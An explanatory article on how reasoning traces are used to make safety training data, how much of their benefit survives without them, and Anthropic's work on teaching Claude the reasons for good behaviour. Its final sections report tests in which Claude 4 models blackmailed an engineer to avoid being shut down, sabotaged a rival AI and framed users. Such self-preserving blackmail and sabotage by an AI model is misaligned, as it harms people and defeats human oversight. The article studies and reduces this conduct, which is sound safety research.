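# Reasoning Traces in AI Safety: Producing Training Data versus Thinking at Deployment

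## What a reasoning trace is and the three points at which it can be used

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a large language model writes to work through a request before giving its final answer. Developers first wanted traces because they improve results on hard tasks such as mathematics and programming. AI safety researchers have found two more uses for them. Developers have models write traces while producing training data, so that the examples show careful handling of dangerous or ambiguous requests. Many deployed models also write a trace before answering a user, and may use part of it to work out whether and how to help. Writing a trace for every user takes time and money, which raises the question of whether a model that has already learned from carefully reasoned examples still needs to reason in writing when it answers real requests.

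### How a model writes, and why written steps help

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This distribution is written p(· | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks a token from it, adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 of these runs, which are called forward passes.

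Most current models are transformers, in which each pass runs through a fixed stack of layers in order. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed, but nothing from layer 20 can reach layer 3 in the same pass. It can reach layer 3 only through the text, when the model emits a token and the next pass feeds that token into the first layer.

This matters for any problem whose steps depend on one another. One example is to start with 3, square it, keep the last two digits, and repeat: 9, 81, 61, 21. Each number depends on the one before it, and for the general version of this task, with large numbers, researchers conjecture that no way of splitting up the work avoids the long chain of steps. Without a trace, a transformer's number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024)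 proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T steps of trace can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. They also trained transformers on synthetic tasks. One layer was enough for addition modulo 2, which splits easily into parallel parts. On repeated squaring and two other serial tasks, models answering directly needed a huge number of layers or failed, while models that wrote out steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

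*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper bound on this ceiling in real models, measured as the longest chain of elementary operations that can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the whole text in tokens, so doubling the text adds eight operations. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum text length. These bounds allow a good deal of arithmetic, but they are no higher for a harder question of the same length. With a 1,000-token trace, the model can run up to 1,000 passes in sequence.

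*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each written token as a kind of working state for the next pass. It finds that a very short trace, one whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, adds little computational power. A trace that grows in proportion to the input adds more. All of these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings, but they don't guarantee that training will find those settings.

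How much a model can do without writing anything down is also changing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a design that reuses layers before emitting a token, so that part of the reasoning never appears in natural language. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the extent of this reuse. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers does not remove the visible trace, and that making a model bigger also moves computation out of the text. Still, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that Astra appears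 to solve hard competition mathematics with no written steps. Whether a task "needs" a trace therefore depends on the model, and an answer from 2024 may not hold for a model from 2026.

It is also unclear whether safety decisions require long chains of dependent steps. Recognising a blunt request for bomb-making instructions probably takes little more serial work than recognising what any other sentence is about. A request hidden in a cipher takes more, because the model has to decode it first, and so does one that depends on how several clauses of a policy fit together. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect traces to help with some safety decisions, but not with all of them.

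### Reasoning models and direct answers

Most capable models will write out steps if the prompt asks for them. Li and colleagues note that simply telling a model to think step by step improves results, and that worked examples help even when they contain mistakes. A reasoning model is one whose developer has trained it to write a trace before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for one. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. A direct answer is one with no trace before it.

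The trace is ordinary generated text. *What is reasoning*, a software developer's explainer, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model puts special marker tokens around the trace, and a program uses them to separate the trace from the final answer.

On some models the user can switch the trace off, so researchers can compare the same model on the same requests with and without thinking. The strongest models increasingly lack this option. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, users cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also has it. Users can still turn thinking off on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Public comparisons of this kind therefore mostly cover smaller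 or older models.

Even when thinking is on, the model may not produce a trace. Anthropic's adaptive setting, for example, lets the model skip the trace on a simple request. Google advises its customers that fact retrieval and classification don't require thinking, and some safety decisions look a lot like classification.

### Terms for training and measuring

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer further trains an existing model to reproduce chosen example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation means training a model on text written by another model, or by the same model under different conditions. In context distillation, the model answers with extra instructions in its prompt, and the developer then trains it to give those answers without the instructions.

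A safety specification is the developer's written rules on what the model should do, refuse or handle with care. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes one at OpenAI that sorts requests within each topic into those the model should fulfil, those it should refuse, and those that call for a "safe completion", a careful reply for cases where simply complying and simply refusing could each do harm. The detailed rules for a single topic are 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long.

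Two numbers measure how well a model follows such rules. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with; testers often disguise these requests to get past its training. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. Both numbers are needed because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

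### Three decisions about a trace

"Training a model to reason about safety" can describe quite different things, because it runs together three decisions that a developer can make separately:

- whether a model writes a trace while producing the training data;
- whether that trace stays in the text that the developer trains the model to reproduce;
- whether the finished model writes a trace when it answers users.

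A developer can generate traces to get better answers, delete them, and train on the answers alone, or train on the traces and then run the model with thinking off. A reasoning model that was never trained on a worked example about safety will still write a trace when it receives a dangerous request, because it learned to write traces while training on mathematics and code.

The decisions affect one another. A model trained on examples of the form request, trace, answer will tend to produce that form, so switching the trace off at deployment puts it in a situation its training did not cover. Reinforcement learning also makes the decisions harder to separate. Nobody chooses example texts for it, but when an answer scores well, training usually makes the trace that led to it more likely too, even if the scorer never read the trace.

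One example of a borderline request is a question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous to take in one day. The person asking might be a parent who has found an open packet, a carer who has lost count of the doses, or someone thinking about suicide. The question would fall under two topics in OpenAI's specification, medical advice and self-harm. The specification allows educational discussion of suicide but calls for a safe completion when there are signs that the user intends to self-harm.

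To produce training data, the developer gives a model this question and the relevant rules, and may have it reason before it answers. In the trace, the model might note that the message contains no sign of distress, that the daily limit is printed on the packet anyway, and that an overdose can do serious damage before the person feels ill. It then gives the printed limit, warns against exceeding it, and tells the reader to call a poison line at once if someone already has. If the developer wants only a good answer to train on, the trace is no longer needed.

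Next the developer assembles the training example, which contains the question and the answer, with or without the trace. Without the trace, the model learns what a good reply to this kind of question looks like, but it can learn the reasons only by inferring them from many such replies. If the trace is included, the model also learns to write out the considerations. In either case, the developer can remove the rules from the prompt.

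Once the model is in use, a different person asks the same question but adds that it has been a terrible month and nothing much matters any more. Suppose no training example had quite this combination. With thinking on, the model may write that the last sentence changes how to read the first, and those words then feed into every token of the reply. With thinking off, the model has to register the difference in the passes that produce the reply's opening words, because the first sentence already either states a dosage or expresses concern. A well-trained model may well manage this, but only tests can show whether it does so reliably.

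The table compares four approaches on the three decisions. Its entries for Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment follow Guan and colleagues' comparison of the two.

| Approach | Trace written to produce training data? | Trace kept in the training text? | Trace written at deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Yes, in the form of critiques | No | No |
| Context distillation | Optional | Optional | Optional |
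| Deliberative alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specification placed in the prompt at deployment | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries need qualification. Guan and colleagues call the critiques in Constitutional AI only loosely analogous to a chain of thought, because they comment on an existing draft. Its "No" at deployment describes the method as first published, but a developer could also apply it to a model that writes traces. Context distillation is marked "optional" throughout because the term refers only to removing the instructions from the prompt. Deliberative alignment uses context distillation to build its data and keeps the trace. The last row assumes a reasoning model that is instructed to check the rules before answering.

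### Who can read the trace

The company that runs a model can read the whole reasoning trace, but its users generally cannot. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace, though users can request a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models, they get an empty field unless they request one. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers an optional summary. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, gives safety as the reason. Google's users get summaries as well. All three companies charge customers for the full trace, including the parts they never see.

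An outside researcher who studies the "reasoning" of one of these hosted models is therefore reading a second model's paraphrase of it. Even the raw trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what determined the answer, and a summary adds to that doubt. Outside researchers can read raw traces mainly from models that people can download and run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss puts its raw trace in a separate "analysis" channel, where whoever runs the model can read all of it.

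## Reasoning to produce training data, then deleting the trace

In 2022, before developers routinely trained models to write traces for users, Anthropic used written reasoning to produce safety training data and then deleted the reasoning. Researchers have since worked out mathematically what this kind of training does and measured how much of the benefit of reasoning remains without the trace.

### Constitutional AI

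In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour. In one example, the prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app that would do it. The researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it wrote a critique saying that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the hack.

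The training example keeps only the original request and the revision, leaving out the first reply, the critique and the instructions. It has the same format as a request followed by a first reply, so the researchers could feed it back in and revise it again. They did this four times per prompt, each time picking one of 16 written principles at random. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

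Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by skipping it and asking for the revision directly. With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless. With large models the difference was barely noticeable, which is perhaps unsurprising for requests as crude as the wifi one, where a capable model only needs to be told to remove the harm. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the researchers kept the critique step because it might make the process more transparent.

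Crowdworkers judged the model trained on revisions to be less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. A second stage, which used reasoning differently, produced a bigger improvement.

### Reasoning in the labeller, and why its labels needed clamping

In the second stage, a model replaces the human labellers. The revision-trained assistant writes two replies to a prompt. A "feedback model" reads the prompt, both replies and one of the principles, then chooses reply (A) or (B). The researchers use these choices to train a preference model that can score any reply, then use the scores for reinforcement learning.

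The feedback model can reason step by step before it chooses a reply. On 438 test comparisons the researchers wrote, this made the larger models significantly better at picking the right one. The reasoning affects the assistant only through the labels and the scores that come from them.

Reasoning also made the labels overconfident. Without it, the feedback model might put 70% on (A) and 30% on (B). Bai and colleagues used these probabilities directly as training targets, and found that this worked much better than rounding them to 1 and 0. But a trace usually concludes that one response is better, and after that conclusion the model gives that response a probability near 1, even if the decision was close.

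This matters because of how preference models work. The usual design gives the two replies scores r_A and r_B and computes the probability that A is better as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The scores have to differ by about 4.6 to match a label of 99%, but only by about 0.4 to match a label of 60%. Near-certain labels therefore produce large score differences between replies that may be almost equally good, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring ones. In the experiments, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies. The fix was to clamp the labels, so that anything above 60% became 60% and anything below 40% became 40%. Looser limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the tighter ones helped more.

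With clamped labels, the assistant whose labeller had reasoned was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one whose labeller had not. Both were significantly more harmless than the models trained with human feedback, and they almost never gave evasive replies. Training for too long caused problems such as harsh replies and stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The results show that a model that answers directly can behave much better after training on labels produced by reasoning that was then deleted. The researchers did not test whether the same assistant would have done even better with a trace at deployment.

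### Context distillation

Constitutional AI deletes the instructions as well as the critique, but deleting instructions is an older idea. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to act as though a prompt were there. The prompt was fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Placing it before a request improved a model's behaviour, even on tests of harmfulness, although none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing to do harm. Context distillation worked about as well as the prompt itself on many of the tests, but not on all.

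Write c for the prompt, x for the request, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the copy in training, where θ stands for its parameters. The training minimises

KL( p₀(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when they match, which here means the new model without the prompt behaves exactly like the old model with it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) also defines context distillation with a KL divergence, and describes safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for it because they otherwise have to stay in the model's input throughout deployment.

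This basic version has no reasoning trace. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) added one. A "teacher" receives the request with detailed instructions, writes out its working and then answers. A function f selects which part of this output to keep. The "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, sees the request with minimal instructions and learns to produce what f kept. The method removes the detailed instructions, and if f keeps only the final answer, it removes the reasoning too.

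They tested this on adding numbers of up to eight digits. A small model that wrote out its working got 93% right. The student, answering directly, got 0% right before training and 95% afterwards. Training first on written working and then on direct answers, with the same amount of data, reached only 72%. But the gain was much smaller in an 11-billion-parameter model that they also wanted to keep good at a wide range of language tasks. They mixed 10,000 addition examples with more than 65,000 general ones, and the model's accuracy on direct answers rose from 1% to 17%.

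The two experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the mixing. Safety training is still closer to the second, since developers want the assistant to keep its other abilities. Bai and colleagues left context distillation out of their training because the improvement from reinforcement learning was much larger.

### What the two losses teach

Suppose a model produces training data by writing a trace z for a request x, with probability q(z | x), and then an answer y, with probability q(y | x, z). The developer deletes z and trains a new model on the loss

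L_answer = −log p_θ(y | x).

This number is small when the new model gives the answer y a high probability. The trace does not appear in it. But the trace did influence which answers ended up in the data. Over many samples, the answers to request x follow the distribution

q̄(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) q(y | x, z),

which is the average of the answer probabilities over all the traces the first model might write, weighted by how likely each trace is. The expected loss equals a constant plus KL( q̄(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ), so the best the new model can do is to match q̄. In other words, it learns to answer directly with the same frequencies that the first model reached by reasoning.

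A developer who keeps the trace, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment, trains on a different loss:

L_trace = −log p_θ(z, y | x) = −log p_θ(z | x) − log p_θ(y | x, z).

The first term trains the model to write the trace, and the second trains it to answer given the trace. Neither term trains the model to answer x without a trace, as it would have to with thinking off.

A model that fits L_trace perfectly and writes a trace each time also gives answer y with probability q̄(y | x), so with perfect training both models would give each answer with the same probability. Deleting the trace therefore keeps the developer's target answers the same but changes how the model has to arrive at them. Without a trace, the model can't work things out in text first and has to do so inside the network as it writes the answer. The formulas also don't determine how either model will behave on requests unlike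 those in its training data.

The problem with the labels in Constitutional AI was that each came from a single trace, which gives a probability q(y | x, z) close to 0 or 1. A sensible label for a close decision would be q̄, the average over many traces, which could easily be 70%. Estimating that average requires sampling several traces for every label. Bai and colleagues averaged five on their test comparisons, which brought a small further improvement, but for training they used one trace and clamped the result.

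### An example with ten traces

Suppose a model writes ten traces about the earlier painkiller question. Eight end in a careful answer and two in a refusal. Count all the careful answers as one outcome, and let p be the probability that the newly trained model gives a careful answer. Its average loss over the ten examples is

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is about 0.50. A model that answered carefully 95% of the time would have a higher loss, about 0.64, because it would give the two refusals very low probabilities. So training on all ten examples produces a model that randomly refuses about one in five people who ask this question.

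The developer could instead take a majority vote and throw out the two refusals. The loss becomes −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the model learns to answer carefully nearly every time.

Voting makes a model more consistent, but it makes the model safer only if the majority is right. If eight of the ten traces had ended in a refusal of this reasonable question, the same filter would have turned an 80% refusal rate into one near 100%. And if the request had contained a worrying detail that came up in only two traces, the filter would have deleted the two best examples.

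Deleting the traces also removes the reason why some responses were refusals and others were not. Perhaps the two refusals came after the original model guessed in its traces that the person might be suicidal. The new model could infer this only from many other requests in which refusals coincide with signs of distress.

### How much of the benefit survives

In 2024, researchers tested this recipe on several tasks with a method they called System 2 distillation. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using various step-by-step procedures, filtered many of the answers by majority vote or a similar consistency check, deleted the intermediate text, and trained the same model on the remaining questions and answers.

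One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model got 30% right when answering directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After training on filtered answers it had produced with rephrasing, it got 98% right without rephrasing. Reasoning explains only part of this gain. Training on the model's direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5%, and training on the unfiltered answers from rephrasing gave 87.5%.

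The task most relevant to safety used questions that included a misleading opinion from the user, which tends to pull a model's answer towards it. Rewriting the question without the opinion before answering it helped a lot, and the trained model did about as well without this step. But the method failed on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, where the trained model did poorly when it had to answer without writing out its working. Only 57% of the answers in its training data were correct, which may partly explain the failure.

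*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) came close to comparing the two losses directly. The researchers trained copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's responses to questions from many fields, using either the full traces or only the final answers. The original model scored 29.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The copy trained on answers alone scored 34.0% and wrote an average of 321 tokens per question, while the copy trained on full traces scored 37.6% and wrote 8,741. Training on answers alone therefore produced more than half of the improvement that training on full traces did.

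Neither copy could switch to the other's way of answering, though. When told to think carefully, the answer-only copy wrote a little more and did slightly worse. The other copy still wrote more than 5,000 tokens when told to answer without thinking. The researchers avoided this by training on a mix of full traces for hard questions and plain answers for the rest. The resulting model scored 34.5% in about 800 tokens when told not to think, and 38.9% when told to think. None of the questions were about safety, but the lesson probably still applies. Training on answers alone may leave a model unable to use a trace well if the developer later decides it needs one.

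### Masked self-distillation

In ordinary fine-tuning on answers, the student only ever sees answers that the teacher wrote. It gets no practice at continuing from its own openings, which may be worse. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, had the student write the answers instead. A frozen copy of the same model reads the request and a finished trace z, and then supplies its own probabilities for each next token of the student's answer. The student sees only the request, and training minimises

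Σ_t KL( p_θ(· | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) ‖ p₀(· | x, z, y₁…y_{t−1}) ),

averaged over answers y that the student writes. The student is learning to continue each answer as if it had read the trace. The researchers could also show the teacher only the first part of the trace, such as the first 70%. The student then learns to skip that part and write out the rest.

A four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86% on GSM8K with thinking off and 94% with thinking on. After training with the whole trace hidden from the student, it scored about 92% with thinking off and used about an eighth as many tokens as it had with thinking on. That is still nearly 300 tokens per problem, easily enough to show some working in the answer itself.

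The second task was graph colouring, where the model must assign colours to points so that no two connected points share one. An answer is a list of colours about 70 tokens long, with no room for working. The same model scored 29% with thinking off and 92% with thinking on. The table gives its accuracy after different kinds of training on this task.

| Training on graph colouring | Similar graphs | Harder graphs | GSM8K |
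|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 88.7% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Masked self-distillation, whole trace hidden | 11.5% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the last 30% of the trace and the answer | 94.2% | 52.7% | 68.5% |
| Masked self-distillation, first 70% of the trace hidden | 97.5% | 79.5% | 87.7% |

Fine-tuning on answers alone scored well in the first column, but what the model learned worked only on graphs like those it had trained on. It also lost the ability to do primary-school maths, and on GSM8K it kept generating text until it hit the token limit. Masked self-distillation preserved the model's other skills but could not teach it to colour graphs without any working. Hiding only part of the trace worked best.

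Safety training differs from these puzzles in many ways, but the first row is still a warning for anyone who trains on safe answers with the reasoning removed, because a test set that resembles the training data would not have revealed the problem.

### Moving the decision into the first token

Many safety decisions are choices from a short list, such as whether to help, refuse or ask for more information. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, trained models to make such choices in a single forward pass. They label the options (A), (B) and so on, end the prompt right before the letter, and read off the probability of each letter.

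To train the model, they let it reason about each question twice. At the end of each trace they record the probabilities of the letters, and they average the two sets:

q̄(y | x) ≈ ½ [ q(y | x, z₁) + q(y | x, z₂) ].

This is the average over traces from the earlier formula, estimated from two samples. The model then learns to produce these probabilities with no trace. An extra term in the loss keeps it close to its original behaviour. The method needs no correct answers, so any question with a list of options can serve as training data. The researchers used 39,279 questions for their larger model.

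They built that model from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 73.8% on their benchmark with thinking off and 79.5% with thinking on. The trained version scored 79.2% in one pass. Its confidence was also more accurate, differing from how often it was right by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the probabilities the original model wrote after thinking.

The overall score averages over large differences between tasks. Training recovered most of the benefit of thinking on AgentHarm, which tested whether the model could judge requests as harmful, and on tests of recognising emotions and what a user wants. It recovered a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult academic questions. Duan and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning on the first group of tasks mostly weighs the evidence for each option, and the result fits into one prediction, while reasoning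 on the second group computes intermediate results that later steps need.

The AgentHarm result is the most direct evidence here that a model can absorb reasoning about safety, but it has limits. The training questions included a group on safety, so the model had seen this kind of judgement before. Labelling a request as harmful is also easier than writing a good reply to it, especially when the right reply is partly helpful. The student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the thinking model already did poorly, and training on its conclusions lowered accuracy.

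Small errors can also add up over a series of decisions. The same researchers had Jev, a commercial model that decides in one pass, choose each action for an agent that handles simulated retail and airline customers. The share of tasks completed fell from 77.6% to 66.1%. Jev's training method is not public, so this isn't a test of deleted traces, but it does show that fast decisions can reduce success on long tasks.

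### When the trace comes back in the answer

A model that scores better with thinking off may have started to reason in its answers without having absorbed any reasoning. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, found this in a popular method where the teacher has thinking turned on and sees a reference solution, while the student has thinking turned off.

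On competition maths, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 19.3% with thinking off. Training with this method raised its score to 33.1%, or to 44.6% when the teacher couldn't see the reference solution. When the researchers instead turned off the teacher's thinking, the student's score stayed at around 20%. So the improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode, not from its access to the solution.

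With thinking off, the students were still writing out a trace in their answers, closing it, and then giving a clean solution. Their answers were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, depending on model size. In some runs, up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that closes a thinking section, although no such section was open. With thinking on, the scores of all but the smallest model rose by only about one or two points.

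The experiments covered maths, code, science and tool use, but the same thing could happen in safety training. A developer might believe that a model now makes careful decisions directly, when it is actually reasoning in its visible output. An easy way to check is to compare answer lengths before and after training. Masked self-distillation passes this check on GSM8K, where the trained model's answers were only slightly longer than the original model's 260 tokens. Accuracy with thinking off is not enough to distinguish a model that decides directly from one that reasons in its visible output.

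### What may not fit in one pass

Training doesn't add layers to a network, so it cannot raise the limit on how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. A model that has to give its decision in the first token of its answer has only one forward pass to compute it, however many correct answers it has trained on.

Some tasks look more sequential than they are. People add long numbers one column at a time, carrying as they go, but the carries can all be worked out in parallel. That may be why a small model could learn to add directly. A model can also memorise the result of a chain it has seen many times, as people do with times tables. The number of steps in a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do without it.

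In practice, models often fail on problems that need far fewer steps than the theoretical limit. Duan and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to divide two numbers and round the result to the nearest whole number, choosing examples that all fell close to a rounding boundary. Division like this takes few steps compared with the thousands of sequential operations that one pass allows. With thinking off, 99% of the model's answers were within one of the correct number, but only 53% were exactly right. With thinking on, 98% were exactly right.

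A safety decision can also require several steps. Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant that may discuss maximum doses with staff but not with customers. A user mentions that she is fifteen, then later in the conversation says she is a nurse there. The model has to notice the conflict, decide that she is probably not on the staff, find the rule for customers, and check whether an emergency exception applies. A model trained on thousands of similar conversations may recognise the pattern at once, but one that has never seen this combination has to put the steps together itself. With thinking off, it may conclude only that a nurse is asking about doses.

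A direct answer can still include some reasoning if it lays out the considerations before the decision. The answers in Anthropic's ethical-advice data give their reasons this way.

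## Teaching the reasons for good behaviour without a thinking trace

Anthropic created its ethical-advice data after tests in which its Claude 4 models, placed in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trained later models not to do this. They found that examples of good behaviour helped far more when the assistant also explained why it was behaving that way. "Extended thinking", Anthropic's name for a separate reasoning trace, was turned off in the training examples, so the explanations were part of the text that a user would see.

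### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

The tests measure what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. A model works as an agent, using tools such as email, and has a chance to harm someone to protect itself or its goals. In one blackmail scenario, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. It reads in the company's email that an employee called Kyle is going to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and it also finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe.

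Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the company later added two more settings. In one, the model can sabotage a competing AI's research, and in the other it can frame a user for serious crimes to gain things like wealth and power. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

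Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from vast amounts of text. That text includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

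### Correct behaviour with and without the reasons

The researchers first trained the model on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots and sampled the model's responses. A second model then selected the responses where the assistant had not misbehaved. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered its average rate of misconduct across the three tests from 22% to 15%.

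That is a small effect, considering that every example showed the right choice in a situation very like the test. This is probably because the model had written the responses itself, so the filter removed its worst behaviour but otherwise kept what it already tended to write. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning was even less effective, and the researchers suspect that this model was also poor at judging such situations.

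They then used context distillation to get better responses, placing extra instructions in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before a conversation. The most effective version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents and strongly opposes deception. This assistant argues openly for changing rules it finds unjust but leaves the decision to people. Training on the resulting transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from 29 to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. The results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

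Two of the published excerpts show the difference. The AI behaves correctly in both, but gives much better reasons in the second. In the first, written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its analysis on how the rival threatens its goals, then says in a sentence or two that it won't sabotage it. In the second, the AI could alter performance data to save its position. It notes that this would be falsifying records, agrees that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

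Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The added instructions also asked for honesty and deference to people, and the model might have learned those attitudes from what the assistant did as well as from how it explained itself. A cleaner test, which they do not report, would remove the explanations from the better transcripts and train on the remaining actions.

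### Advice for people in ethical dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. The models trained on honeypots behaved better in honeypots, but they did not improve on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which another AI looks for many kinds of misconduct. The researchers therefore wanted training data that did not resemble the tests.

They settled on what they call "difficult advice", conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user typically has a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct in the honeypots to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of the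 automated assessment.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked at random, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Attackers have been exploiting the delay, but the approval rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a number, since it doesn't know the grid and the choice belongs to the people responsible for it. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of the earlier blackout, then suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse and speeding up approval for the rest. As in the honeypots, a human check stands in the way of an urgent goal, though nobody threatens to shut Claude down.

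A six-step pipeline produced the data. It relies on Claude's constitution, a long document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh its priorities.

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. A model generates scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Claude drafts the prompt for each scenario.
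4. Claude reviews the draft and makes it more realistic, for example by removing background that a real person would not bother to give.
5. A model writes a first response, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reads the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misconduct rate to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as the untrained model's 22%, even though the responses from step 5 already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The rewriting in step 6 therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, though it isn't clear whether this was because of better reasons, better advice or something else. The step resembles the critique and revision in Constitutional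 AI.

Kutasov and colleagues chose the themes of the advice data with the tested failure in mind, although the conversations have a different format from the honeypots and put someone else in the dilemma. In a more detailed account of the pipeline, they explain that they first gave the model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and then asked it which principles in the constitution were relevant. The experiment shows that a lesson can carry over from giving advice to taking action, but not that training on good ethical advice in general would fix a problem nobody had thought of.

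### Documents and stories

Because the advice data worked, the researchers tried to teach the constitution more directly. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on AI-written texts that look like ordinary pretraining material. A document can describe someone's careful thinking at length without being a conversation, so the developer doesn't have to write that thinking into the assistant's own trace.

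To get enough variety, Claude listed about a hundred types of document and split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It wrote documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. A final scoring step removed any documents that conflicted with the constitution. The researchers wanted some of the documents to be neutral or critical about the constitution, as some real writing about it would be. They also generated fiction about admirable AIs, in which the narrator describes the AI's thoughts and its reasons for acting.

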